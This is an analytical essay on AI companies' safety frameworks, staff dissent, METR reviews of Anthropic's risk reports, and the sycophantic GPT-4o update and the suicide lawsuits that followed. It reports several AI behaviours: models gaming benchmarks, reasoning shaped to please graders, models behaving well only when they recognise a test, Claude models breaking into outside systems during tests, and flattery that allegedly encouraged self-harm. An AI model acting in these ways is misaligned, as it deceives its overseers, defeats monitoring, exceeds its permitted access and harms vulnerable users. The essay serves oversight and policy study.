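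In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a press report that OpenAI was using designs that are harder to monitor, and say the report damaged their own efforts to limit such designs. They write that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the investigation, and that staff now have to guess what is allowed. They urge OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

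OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the three recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. OpenAI has not disclosed what the violations were, and METR declined to comment.

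The accounts conflict most directly on whether the rules were clear at the time. Dated copies of OpenAI's policies would largely settle this, but neither side has published them. Both sides could be partly right, since a general rule about sensitive information may have been clear while nobody had worked out how it applied to an engineer whose task was to help outsiders investigate the company. Managers then have wide discretion over whom to punish, and other staff will avoid anything that might resemble the offence. That would produce the fear the three describe even if OpenAI had good grounds in every case.

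The three different reasons don't settle the matter either. A single leak investigation could easily turn up unrelated violations by several people. A company that wanted to get rid of outspoken employees could also find such violations, since close inspection would turn up some fault in how most people handle documents and inboxes.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document about safety precautions that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing the sensitive parts. He also said the company had earlier warned him for sending directors a memo about weak security. Safety researchers often need outside criticism of their work, so such disputes will probably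 recur wherever a company is vague about what staff may share.

None of the three could have relied on the Preparedness Framework, which does not regulate conversations with evaluators. They appealed instead to the company's working norms and to Altman's September promise. The Safety Advisory Group, which received their letter, has no role in deciding whether to dismiss someone.

OpenAI did not cut off METR, as the three had feared it would. OpenAI's November rules for embedded assessors also gave staff some of the clarity the three had asked for, though mainly by restricting whom they could talk to.

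### Speaking together

A company can dismiss three researchers much more easily than several hundred. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. By September more than 1,300 had signed, according to Nolan. The dismissed researchers say 394 of them, about 30%, were from OpenAI, and credit Wang with coining "pacing".

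The signatories asked a government for help and did not accuse their employers of breaking any framework. The companies' leaders moved towards their position fairly quickly. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman supported him. By November Amodei had put the word "pace" in the title of the essay announcing Anthropic's delay. Both companies also paused some training over the summer while they investigated their models' break-ins, and Nolan connects those pauses with the letter. Yet OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, exactly a month after the letter, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

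The request was easier for a chief executive to accept than a demand to stop, because it would also restrain competitors and an executive who privately wanted to slow down could cite the staff's letter as support. Signing was also safer than filing a complaint, because nobody had to accuse a manager. The letter's success is little evidence of what would happen if 394 people asked OpenAI alone to hold back a finished model.

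OpenAI's employees once forced the company to reverse a major decision. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days. The threat was credible, and the company could not have survived their leaving. The employees used that power to defeat the board, the body meant to check the chief executive. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. Less than a month later OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework, which gave the board the right to reverse leadership's decisions on safety.

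The three researchers ended their 2026 letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan employees had posted in support of Altman when about 700 of them threatened to resign over his firing. Safety staff have never had nearly that many colleagues ready to resign over a safety rule.

### What the public cases leave out

| Case | Written rule that applied | Did staff publicly invoke it? | What happened |
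|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Safety board approval for tests of new models | Yes, after leaving | Microsoft confirmed the unapproved test |
| Leike, May 2024 | Pledge of computing power, outside the framework | He complained of too little computing | OpenAI disbanded the team |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Preparedness Framework, with no minimum testing time | No | OpenAI launched it, later publishing a Medium rating |
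| o3, April 2025 | Preparedness Framework, with no minimum testing time | No | OpenAI launched it, rated below High |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy | No | He left without giving specific reasons |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | None | No | Chief executives endorsed a slowdown |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy, with a narrow duty to delay | No | Two senior colleagues agreed publicly |
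| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, October 2026 | Company rules on sensitive information | They cited working norms and a public promise | OpenAI dismissed them and repeated the promise |
| Robinson, October 2026 | Preparedness Framework | No, he blamed the culture | He left, and OpenAI listed improvements |

Of the people discussed here, only Kokotajlo publicly described a breach of a written rule on testing or releasing models, and that rule came before the frameworks. Perhaps the companies have followed their frameworks closely. But people worried enough to resign apparently found little in the frameworks to cite, and the nine days allowed for testing GPT-4o suggest that this is because a company can rush its tests without breaking a rule that only requires it to run them.

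The public cases also make staff losses look more common than they are. Suppose safety staff at a company raise 20 serious objections in a year and win 15 of them. The wins lead to a delayed feature or a stronger filter and get no publicity. If someone resigns publicly over one of the five losses, outsiders see one failure and no successes, just as they would at a company where staff raised five objections and lost them all. Karnofsky's account of colleagues resisting looser filters is a rare report of the quieter cases, and it became public only because he was defending a new policy.

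People who leave also differ from those who stay. They may be more pessimistic, or have savings and other job offers. Those who stay are biased too, because they often hold shares whose value depends on the company's reputation, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026. Hubinger and Marks are a useful comparison because they shared most of Coxon's beliefs about the danger. Hubinger's estimate was also close to the 10% chance of a catastrophic loss of control that machine learning researchers typically gave in a 2022 survey, so Coxon's view of the risk was not unusual. He and Hubinger differed about whether to keep working at Anthropic despite the risk.

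Confidentiality limits what either side can prove. Robinson and Coxon could describe a culture but could not publish what was said in the meetings that persuaded them. OpenAI may have evidence against the three researchers that it cannot release without exposing private information or inviting a lawsuit. The researchers could best defend themselves by publishing what they sent to METR and others, but that would disclose the kind of material OpenAI accuses them of mishandling.

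## When passing the test replaces judging the risk

OpenAI complied with its framework when it launched GPT-4o, because staff had run the tests and rated the model Medium. But the framework did not require anyone to judge whether nine days of testing was enough to learn how dangerous the model was.

Once a company has a written threshold, passing the test can replace judging the risk even when everyone acts in good faith. Managers learn from the threshold what evidence they need for a launch, and they assign people to the tests that produce it. A specialist worried about a different risk needs time from the same people but has no requirement to cite when asking for it. After a few launches, the company knows much more about whether its models are below the threshold than about whether they are dangerous. It may be nobody's job to raise a harm that no test covers.

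### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, described the general problem in 1975. Central banks had noticed that certain measures of the money supply moved with the economy, and they tried to steer the economy by controlling those measures. Banks and their customers then shifted into kinds of money that the measures left out, and the measures stopped moving with the economy as they had before. Goodhart's law, as people now use it, holds that a measure becomes less informative once people target it.

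Suppose a model could do serious harm in two ways. Each has an 8% chance of happening if nobody works on it, and every two weeks of work on one halves its chance. Only the first harm has a test. A team with eight weeks that splits its time evenly reduces each chance to 2%, for a total of about 4%. A team with twelve weeks that does the same reduces each to 1%, for a total of about 2%. As long as teams split their time evenly, the total is about twice the chance of the tested harm, so the test is a good guide to the overall risk.

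Now the company announces that it will not ship a model unless the tested chance is below 1%. The eight-week team spends all its time on the first danger and lowers its chance to 0.5%. The total is 8.5%, about twice what the same team achieved before the rule, but anyone relying on the old pattern would put it at 1%.

The rule can still help if it brings in more work. If managers worry about the launch date and give the team four extra weeks, which it spends on the second danger, the total falls to 2.5%. So the rule's value depends largely on whether the threshold adds to a company's safety work or only moves it around.

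A team can also improve a score without reducing the danger, for example by training a model on questions like those in the test. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, raises this problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) about tests of whether models have the aims their developers intended. Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the benchmarks that companies report. Anthropic addresses this possibility in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, which includes a section on "Goodharting" in its discussion of training. In August, as thezvi relates, the company disclosed that it had exposed its models' written reasoning to quite a lot of grading pressure. A model graded on its reasoning may learn to write whatever pleases the grader, which makes the reasoning less useful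 for monitoring the model.

### Whose time the rules took

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky warns that a framework demanding a lot of work for a modest gain in safety can pull safety-minded employees away from what should be their top priorities, because they do much of the work that frameworks create. He also fears that people who find a requirement unreasonable will focus on meeting its letter rather than its spirit.

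He describes both of these as risks. Elsewhere in the post he says more bluntly that the old policy had been distorting Anthropic's work on safeguards and risk assessment "on a daily basis". But he doesn't name any project that staff completed only to satisfy the policy's wording, or give a figure for the time lost.

His account of the security work is more informative because it separates new effort from effort diverted from other work. He thinks the ASL-3 standard did good by making Anthropic build up its security capacity, but also drew that capacity towards protecting model weights. The added capacity is like the four extra weeks in the example, and the shift towards weights is like taking weeks away from the untested danger. He also concedes that the researchers who built the jailbreak filters might have spent the time on something more valuable.

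No other Anthropic employee seems to have publicly confirmed or denied that compliance crowded out better work. Karnofsky mentions a fair amount of internal discussion about whether the Roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments, so some of his colleagues evidently saw value in the old rules.

What the company worked on offers some indirect evidence. Karnofsky notes that many of his readers worry more about misaligned AI than about amateurs making weapons. Yet in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the policy had so far come into force mainly over human misuse. The organised, company-wide effort had gone to the danger with an active threshold, as Goodhart's law would predict. Misalignment still had advocates, though. Four people, including Karnofsky, wrote the report on it as practice for obligations that might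 come later, and two more, including Hubinger, reviewed it.

### Small penalties

A rule can redirect effort, and it can also change what people think they are deciding. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) tested this in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*. Participants played managers in an industry under pressure over its toxic emissions. The companies had agreed to run costly equipment that cleans smokestack gas, and each player decided how fully to comply. Some players faced no penalty for cheating, while others faced a small chance of inspection and a small fine.

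In the first two of the three studies, players who faced a weak penalty cooperated less than those who faced none. The second study suggested that this was because people tended to see an ethical decision when there was no penalty and a business decision when there was one. To people thinking about business, the penalty was too small to matter. If cheating saves 5,000 and carries a 5% chance of a 10,000 fine, for example, the expected fine is only 500. The third study supported this account. The size of the penalty affected cooperation among people who saw a business decision, while those who saw an ethical one cooperated regardless.

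One way to understand the result comes from a later review by Weber, Kopelman and Messick, *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, which proposes that people ask themselves, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" A fine changes the situation, and so it changes their answer.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a similar effect outside the laboratory in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Six of ten day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness rose to about twice its earlier level and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. But a 2011 meta-analysis by Daniel Balliet and colleagues, which pooled 187 results, found that punishments increased cooperation on average. In some conservation experiments, people even felt guiltier about not cooperating when there were formal sanctions. So although weak penalties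 can backfire, it would be wrong to conclude that people behave best without rules.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the threat of a pause with a mild penalty. If someone misses a Roadmap goal, according to Karnofsky, "leadership will be annoyed and performance reviews will reflect this". If the smokestack result carries over, this penalty could be worse than the threat of a pause, because it is strong enough to make staff think about targets instead of danger but too weak to make them meet the targets. Karnofsky is more hopeful, because he expects the Roadmap's more specific and realistic goals to help make up for the weaker threat.

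Whether a penalty replaces people's judgment of the risk probably depends on what they have to do. A fine puts a price on the conduct, whereas having to justify a looser filter in the next public report makes people talk about risk. Karnofsky thinks this duty also puts useful pressure on them to avoid risky changes. Students playing factory managers are also a poor stand-in for researchers who joined a company because the danger worries them.

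### A safety case that missed the fire

Developers who distrust pass marks tend to favour safety cases, which let the author use any evidence that supports the argument. Safety cases can also fail, as they have in aviation.

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. It exploded before it could land, killing all fourteen people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely touched a hot-air pipe, a danger that had been present in the design for decades.

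BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had worked with the Ministry of Defence on a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, largely to find hazards of this kind. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to record what they already believed. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and gave the Ministry the impression that it had finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, accepted the work although its representative had not read BAE's reports.

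The fault here lay in making the finished document the target, not in a numerical threshold. Its writers could produce it without learning much about the aircraft. A safety case therefore has no score to game, but its writers can still game the conclusion. An author who has to show that something is safe looks for reasons to think so, as Kunda's experiments would predict.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename the documents "Risk Cases". He also wanted them short, easy to understand and written in-house. Anthropic's Risk Reports follow the first suggestion, since they only have to state the level of risk, but not the second. The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages of formal argument, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog.

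### 1.97 and 2

The August report also shows that a threshold can shape the wording even when little depends on crossing it. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the figure in its automated-research threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speedup above two plausible.

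In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Using figures in the report's private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

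The public sentence was defensible, given that Anthropic believed its estimate was on the high side. But someone planning for the effects of faster research would plan much the same way for 1.97 as for 2.03. The company wrote the sentence for readers who want to know whether it has crossed its threshold, and the difference matters only to them.

Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Instead of starting from those claims, she wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Readers could then judge the evidence for themselves and tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one.

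Her proposal suits the untested danger in the example, because investigators who choose their own questions do not have to start from the company's list. It is less clear how they would get access to a company. Companies let investigators see internal evidence partly because the companies have promised reports that somebody should review.

### METR's review of the July claim

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, as of mid-July 2026, from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it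 made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to give models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that the company had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

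Relying on models' limited ability is a problem for a safety framework, because that limit is the one reason for reassurance that the company is working hard to remove. If the next models are much more capable, the safety argument will have to rest on alignment and monitoring, the parts METR found weakest.

Anthropic combined four lines of evidence to argue that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how it had trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Each line alone supported only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

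Combining weaker evidence in this way works if the lines of evidence can fail separately. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and each line is three times as likely to look reassuring if the model is aligned than if it isn't. Four independent, reassuring lines reduce that chance to about 0.3%. But suppose models can tell when they are being tested and behave well during tests. Then the alignment tests provide no evidence, and neither does much of the experience with earlier models, which faced similar tests. The two remaining lines reduce the chance only to 2.7%, about nine times as high as with four.

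In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested might weaken the results. Anthropic's August report lists the same concern among its limitations. Listing a weakness is better than hiding it, but BAE also listed many hazards that it never resolved.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on the automated-research section of the February report. From that report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated research in an important field. In both cases the company seems to have been right, but outsiders trusted its conclusion for reasons other than the company's argument.

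Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the October review. Around the same time, Amodei answered a different critic, Nathan Calvin, who had included version 3.0 of the policy in a list of Anthropic's failings. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and said it would be a bad sign if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism nearly every day. The need for flexibility would not answer METR's objection that the evidence was too thin.

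### What the required work turned up

The case for required tests and reports is that some of this evidence would not exist without them. A company that sells chatbots has no commercial reason to support a long laboratory trial of whether amateurs can do dangerous biology, as Anthropic did when its quick tests stopped being informative. It would also have little reason to survey its staff about automated research and show outsiders the results. METR found that Anthropic's February summary had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. Nobody outside would have caught this embarrassing slip in a small survey if the company had not had to make its argument in writing.

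Reporting also forces companies to look for problems. After Claude models had broken into outside systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. The framework did not require this search. Staff discovered the gap because they were preparing evidence for an outsider. Karnofsky similarly found it useful to have to write down the case for the ASL-3 safeguards.

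All four break-ins happened during tests of the models' hacking ability. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models also ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. Tests can therefore be dangerous, and a company that rushes through many of them to meet a schedule may add to the risk it wants to measure.

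METR's earlier work gives the defence its clearest support. During METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its staff obtained further non-public evidence, and Anthropic revised its report several times as a result. The Nimrod's independent adviser could have had the same effect if its representative had read the documents. In a report published in April 2026 to carry out version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic admitted errors concerning Mythos Preview that reflected a standard of rigour "insufficient for more capable future models". That was three months before the July models whose risk METR could vouch for only because their abilities were limited.

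## Harms outside the frameworks and the remit of safety teams

A company that tests mainly for the dangers listed in its safety framework still has to deal with other harms. Some of these have already led to lawsuits against developers, including claims that chatbots encouraged delusions and suicide. None of the three leading developers has a capability threshold for emotional harm to its users.

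### What the lists cover

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and declines to tie the term to any legal definition. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

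Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. In April 2026 Google added lower "tracked" levels for significant but less extreme risks. These levels cover weapons, AI research and misalignment, but not cyberattacks or manipulation.

| Risk | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
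|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Removed February 2026 | Under research | Yes, but few safeguards | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | No | Removed April 2025 | Yes, without defined levels | Added September 2025 |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes |
| Misaligned models | Added February 2026 | Under research | Under loss of control | Yes |
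| Emotional harm to users | No | No | No | No |

The developers have moved several of these boundaries with little explanation. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no reason for removing nuclear and radiological weapons, and suggest it may have come to think a catastrophe from them unlikely. Another possible reason, given in OpenAI's legal document, is that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside classified settings, and a would-be builder also needs material that is very hard to get.

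OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its tracked risk categories drew more criticism. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models had already reached "medium" in that category. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on political campaigning and by watching for misuse after release. According to The Decoder, the revised framework tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* criticizes the company for downgrading or excluding key risks. Fortune found experts divided, with some praising the clearer categories.

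Manipulation reappeared a year later in the legal document, because the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to consider it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and relies mainly on monitoring after release. Google DeepMind has gone further, with a category for models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. The company told Axios that it had built new tests for this, some with human participants (Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025)).

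Both companies are mainly concerned with people using a model against others, for example to swing an election. When a chatbot flatters a lonely user until they stop seeing their friends, nobody is using the model against them.

### From a line in a document to a line in a company

Suppose that in the same week, one tester finds that Heron gives unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus, and another finds that it tells unhappy users their families will never understand them.

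At Anthropic, the biology tester's finding goes through the policy's steps, from the specialists to the launch decision and the next Risk Report. The Responsible Scaling Officer must also ensure that this work has enough resources. The second tester may well find a sympathetic colleague on a team that looks after users' wellbeing, but the policy doesn't guarantee that colleague resources or a route to the launch decision. The tester also can't use the policy's reporting channel, which takes complaints about breaches of "this policy".

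Under Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the listed levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". Google means severe and significant risks, and it has other practices for the rest. But people in a launch meeting may well take "acceptable" to cover all of the model's risks.

A framework's risk categories also affect how people spend their time. Misalignment became a formal category at Anthropic in February 2026, and by August it took up at least 67 of the 186 pages of Anthropic's Risk Report. Earlier work also helped bring about the category, since staff had been writing trial reports on sabotage before it existed.

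A company can work hard on a danger that its voluntary framework leaves out. Anthropic, for example, protects its models against use for hacking although the RSP has no cyber category. Staff who thought those protections too weak would have to cite a document other than the RSP.

### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, ten days after dropping persuasion from its framework, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which the model praised absurd business ideas and congratulated someone on giving up their medication. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained the failure on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

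OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, staff scored the model on standard questions, ran safety tests and tried it on a small share of users. The scores were good and the users liked it. Staff also held what they call "vibe checks", in which experienced testers talk to the model, and some testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no launch test for it. According to a New York Times investigation that November, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but users in the trial were more likely to come back each day.

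Leaders had to choose between the testers' impressions and the numbers. They chose the numbers, and OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

A trial of this kind is poor at detecting rare harm. Suppose an update raises satisfaction by 0.1 points for 60% of users and does harm equal to a loss of 10 points to one user in a thousand. The gains add 0.06 points to the average and the harm subtracts 0.01, so the trial shows an improvement. The measured improvement may be even larger if the harmed users also enjoy the conversations.

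OpenAI already knew about the broader danger. In its August 2024 safety document for GPT-4o, it described testers using language that suggested a bond with the model, and said it would study emotional reliance further. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Those who used ChatGPT most each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, though loneliness may have led to the heavy use. In its account of 2 May, OpenAI conceded that research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its launch process, so nobody had to consult the researchers or their findings before a release.

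The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or its personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the trial numbers looked good. It also planned to test directly for sycophancy, let some users try updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged him over months of conversation, and that the company's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody stepped in. They also allege that OpenAI cut short the model's safety testing in 2024, much as some staff had complained at the time. In an amended complaint, they add that the company had twice loosened its instructions to its models on handling talk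 of suicide.

OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The company had acknowledged in August that its safeguards could weaken during very long conversations.

Seven more suits followed that November, four of them over suicides. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). The states mainly claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, particularly for children, when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT fed users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases helped people plan suicide or violence. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users and says it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

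The number of people at risk is uncertain but not small. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most of them were presumably distressed before they talked to the chatbot, and it may have helped some. But even if it contributed to many deaths, they would happen one at a time, so they would never count as a single incident with more than 50 deaths.

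### Would a category have helped the testers?

The old persuasion category would probably not have stopped the April update. OpenAI's beta framework rated models in that category by how well they could change people's beliefs, whereas a sycophantic model makes people more confident in the beliefs they already hold. GPT-4o's Medium rating in 2024 also came from the persuasion category, and it did not delay that launch.

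A category for emotional harm would have had a different weakness. If OpenAI had kept its threshold of thousands of deaths, one update to a chatbot's personality would almost certainly have fallen below it, and the testers would have had to argue against a passed safety test as well as a successful trial.

The assessment might not even have taken place. Google, for example, requires a new assessment of an updated model only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the flattering version of GPT-4o was not notably more capable than the one it replaced.

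The strongest argument for a framework category is that it would have forced somebody to build a test. OpenAI's later work shows what such a test can achieve. In October 2025 the company reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with only 50% for the version already on sale. The 97% deserves some caution because OpenAI wrote the test and defined the right answers. The 50% is more credible, because a company has little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product.

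Even so, the testers most needed a rule for handling doubt, like the one that led to stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. If OpenAI had required someone to explain the testers' unease before launch, the update would at least have waited while they looked into it. The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence comes close to such a rule, and would have helped more than a threshold.

### The case for a short list

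Developers leave ordinary harms out of their frameworks partly because other pressures already push companies to fix them. Injured users can sue, newspapers can report the harm and customers can leave. The public noticed the sycophancy in OpenAI's model within days, and the company reversed it within a week. But customers won't complain that a model is too good at designing viruses until someone has used it for that, so a company has to create that pressure for itself.

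A short list is also easier to enforce. If a framework had forty categories, a model would exceed some limit at almost every launch, and managers would get used to granting exceptions. Staff objections about biological weapons would then stand out less. Anthropic says it wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and leaves other concerns to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI likewise promised "sharper focus" in April 2025. That focus had some effect when Astra reached Critical, because OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards.

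### The case against

Relying on customers is a problem because they may want the harmful product. The fastest feedback OpenAI received on the April update was favourable, and OpenAI launched the update because of it. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, partly to reduce sycophancy, so many users protested that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. Feedback about harm came much more slowly. Adam Raine's parents sued more than four months after his death.

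Safety staff also get most of their practice on ordinary launches. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year to May 2025, while decisions about a catastrophic threshold come up much less often. In the April decision, as in a decision about a dangerous model, experts had a vague worry, the numbers were reassuring, and people were waiting for the product. Managers who learn that they can overrule a vague worry will probably remember it when the worry is about something worse. One episode cannot prove that habits carry over in this way, but it seems likely.

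The boundary between harms inside and outside the frameworks is also doubtful. OpenAI's public guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company's training produced it anyway. This was a small, mostly reversible case of a model acquiring behaviour its developer did not want. Anthropic and Google treat the same problem as a catastrophic risk when the model has more power. A safety team restricted to the catastrophic version misses many of the best chances to study how the problem starts.

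These arguments support a wider remit for safety staff more than a longer list of thresholds. A company can have only a few thresholds because each needs a definition, a test and a prepared response, none of which is needed to give staff the right to raise an objection and get an answer. Anthropic's policy already has one provision of this broader kind. It promises that the company's agreements with staff will not stop them from publicly raising "safety concerns", and it does not limit these to catastrophic ones.

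### Who looks after the rest

OpenAI now handles most of these harms at launch and in its usage rules. Its baseline safety tests for every new model already covered suicide and self-harm, and since October 2025 they have also covered emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. It has added parental controls and a system that estimates whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an updated Model Spec, the company's guidelines for how models should behave, dated 29 October 2026, and a community safety report with new protections for teenagers, dated the next day.

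Anthropic tests its models for sycophancy, requires users of its Claude app to be adults, and runs a classifier that directs people who seem suicidal to human help. Google refers to its general "AI responsibility and safety practices" and says they may lead it to protect a model more strictly than the framework requires.

Job descriptions for safety staff are also beginning to include harms outside the frameworks. When Sam Altman advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, the first challenge he named was the effect of models on mental health, which the Preparedness Framework does not cover.

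Staff who work on these harms have weaker legal protection. California's SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, so it would not normally protect an employee who reported that a chatbot was encouraging suicide. Another California law, SB 243, has since January 2026 required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. An employee who believed the company was breaking that law could report the violation under the state's general whistleblower law, but only if the product counts as a companion chatbot. SB 243 excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and it is less clear whether it covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

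The baseline tests and the promise to block launches on qualitative evidence are company policy, and OpenAI could drop either without amending its framework. It could change that in the rewrite it announced in August 2026. Constantin reports that outside organisations will take part. They could ask OpenAI to include the launch promise in the new text, alongside the thresholds but separate from them. Testers could then see from the list of changes if a later version left it out.

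## What research on corporate codes and compliance programmes found

Safety frameworks are too new and too few to show whether OpenAI's testers would gain much from having the launch promise in the framework itself. But companies have written rules for their own staff for about a century, and researchers have studied whether those rules change conduct in offices, factories and hospitals.

### Seventy-nine studies of business codes

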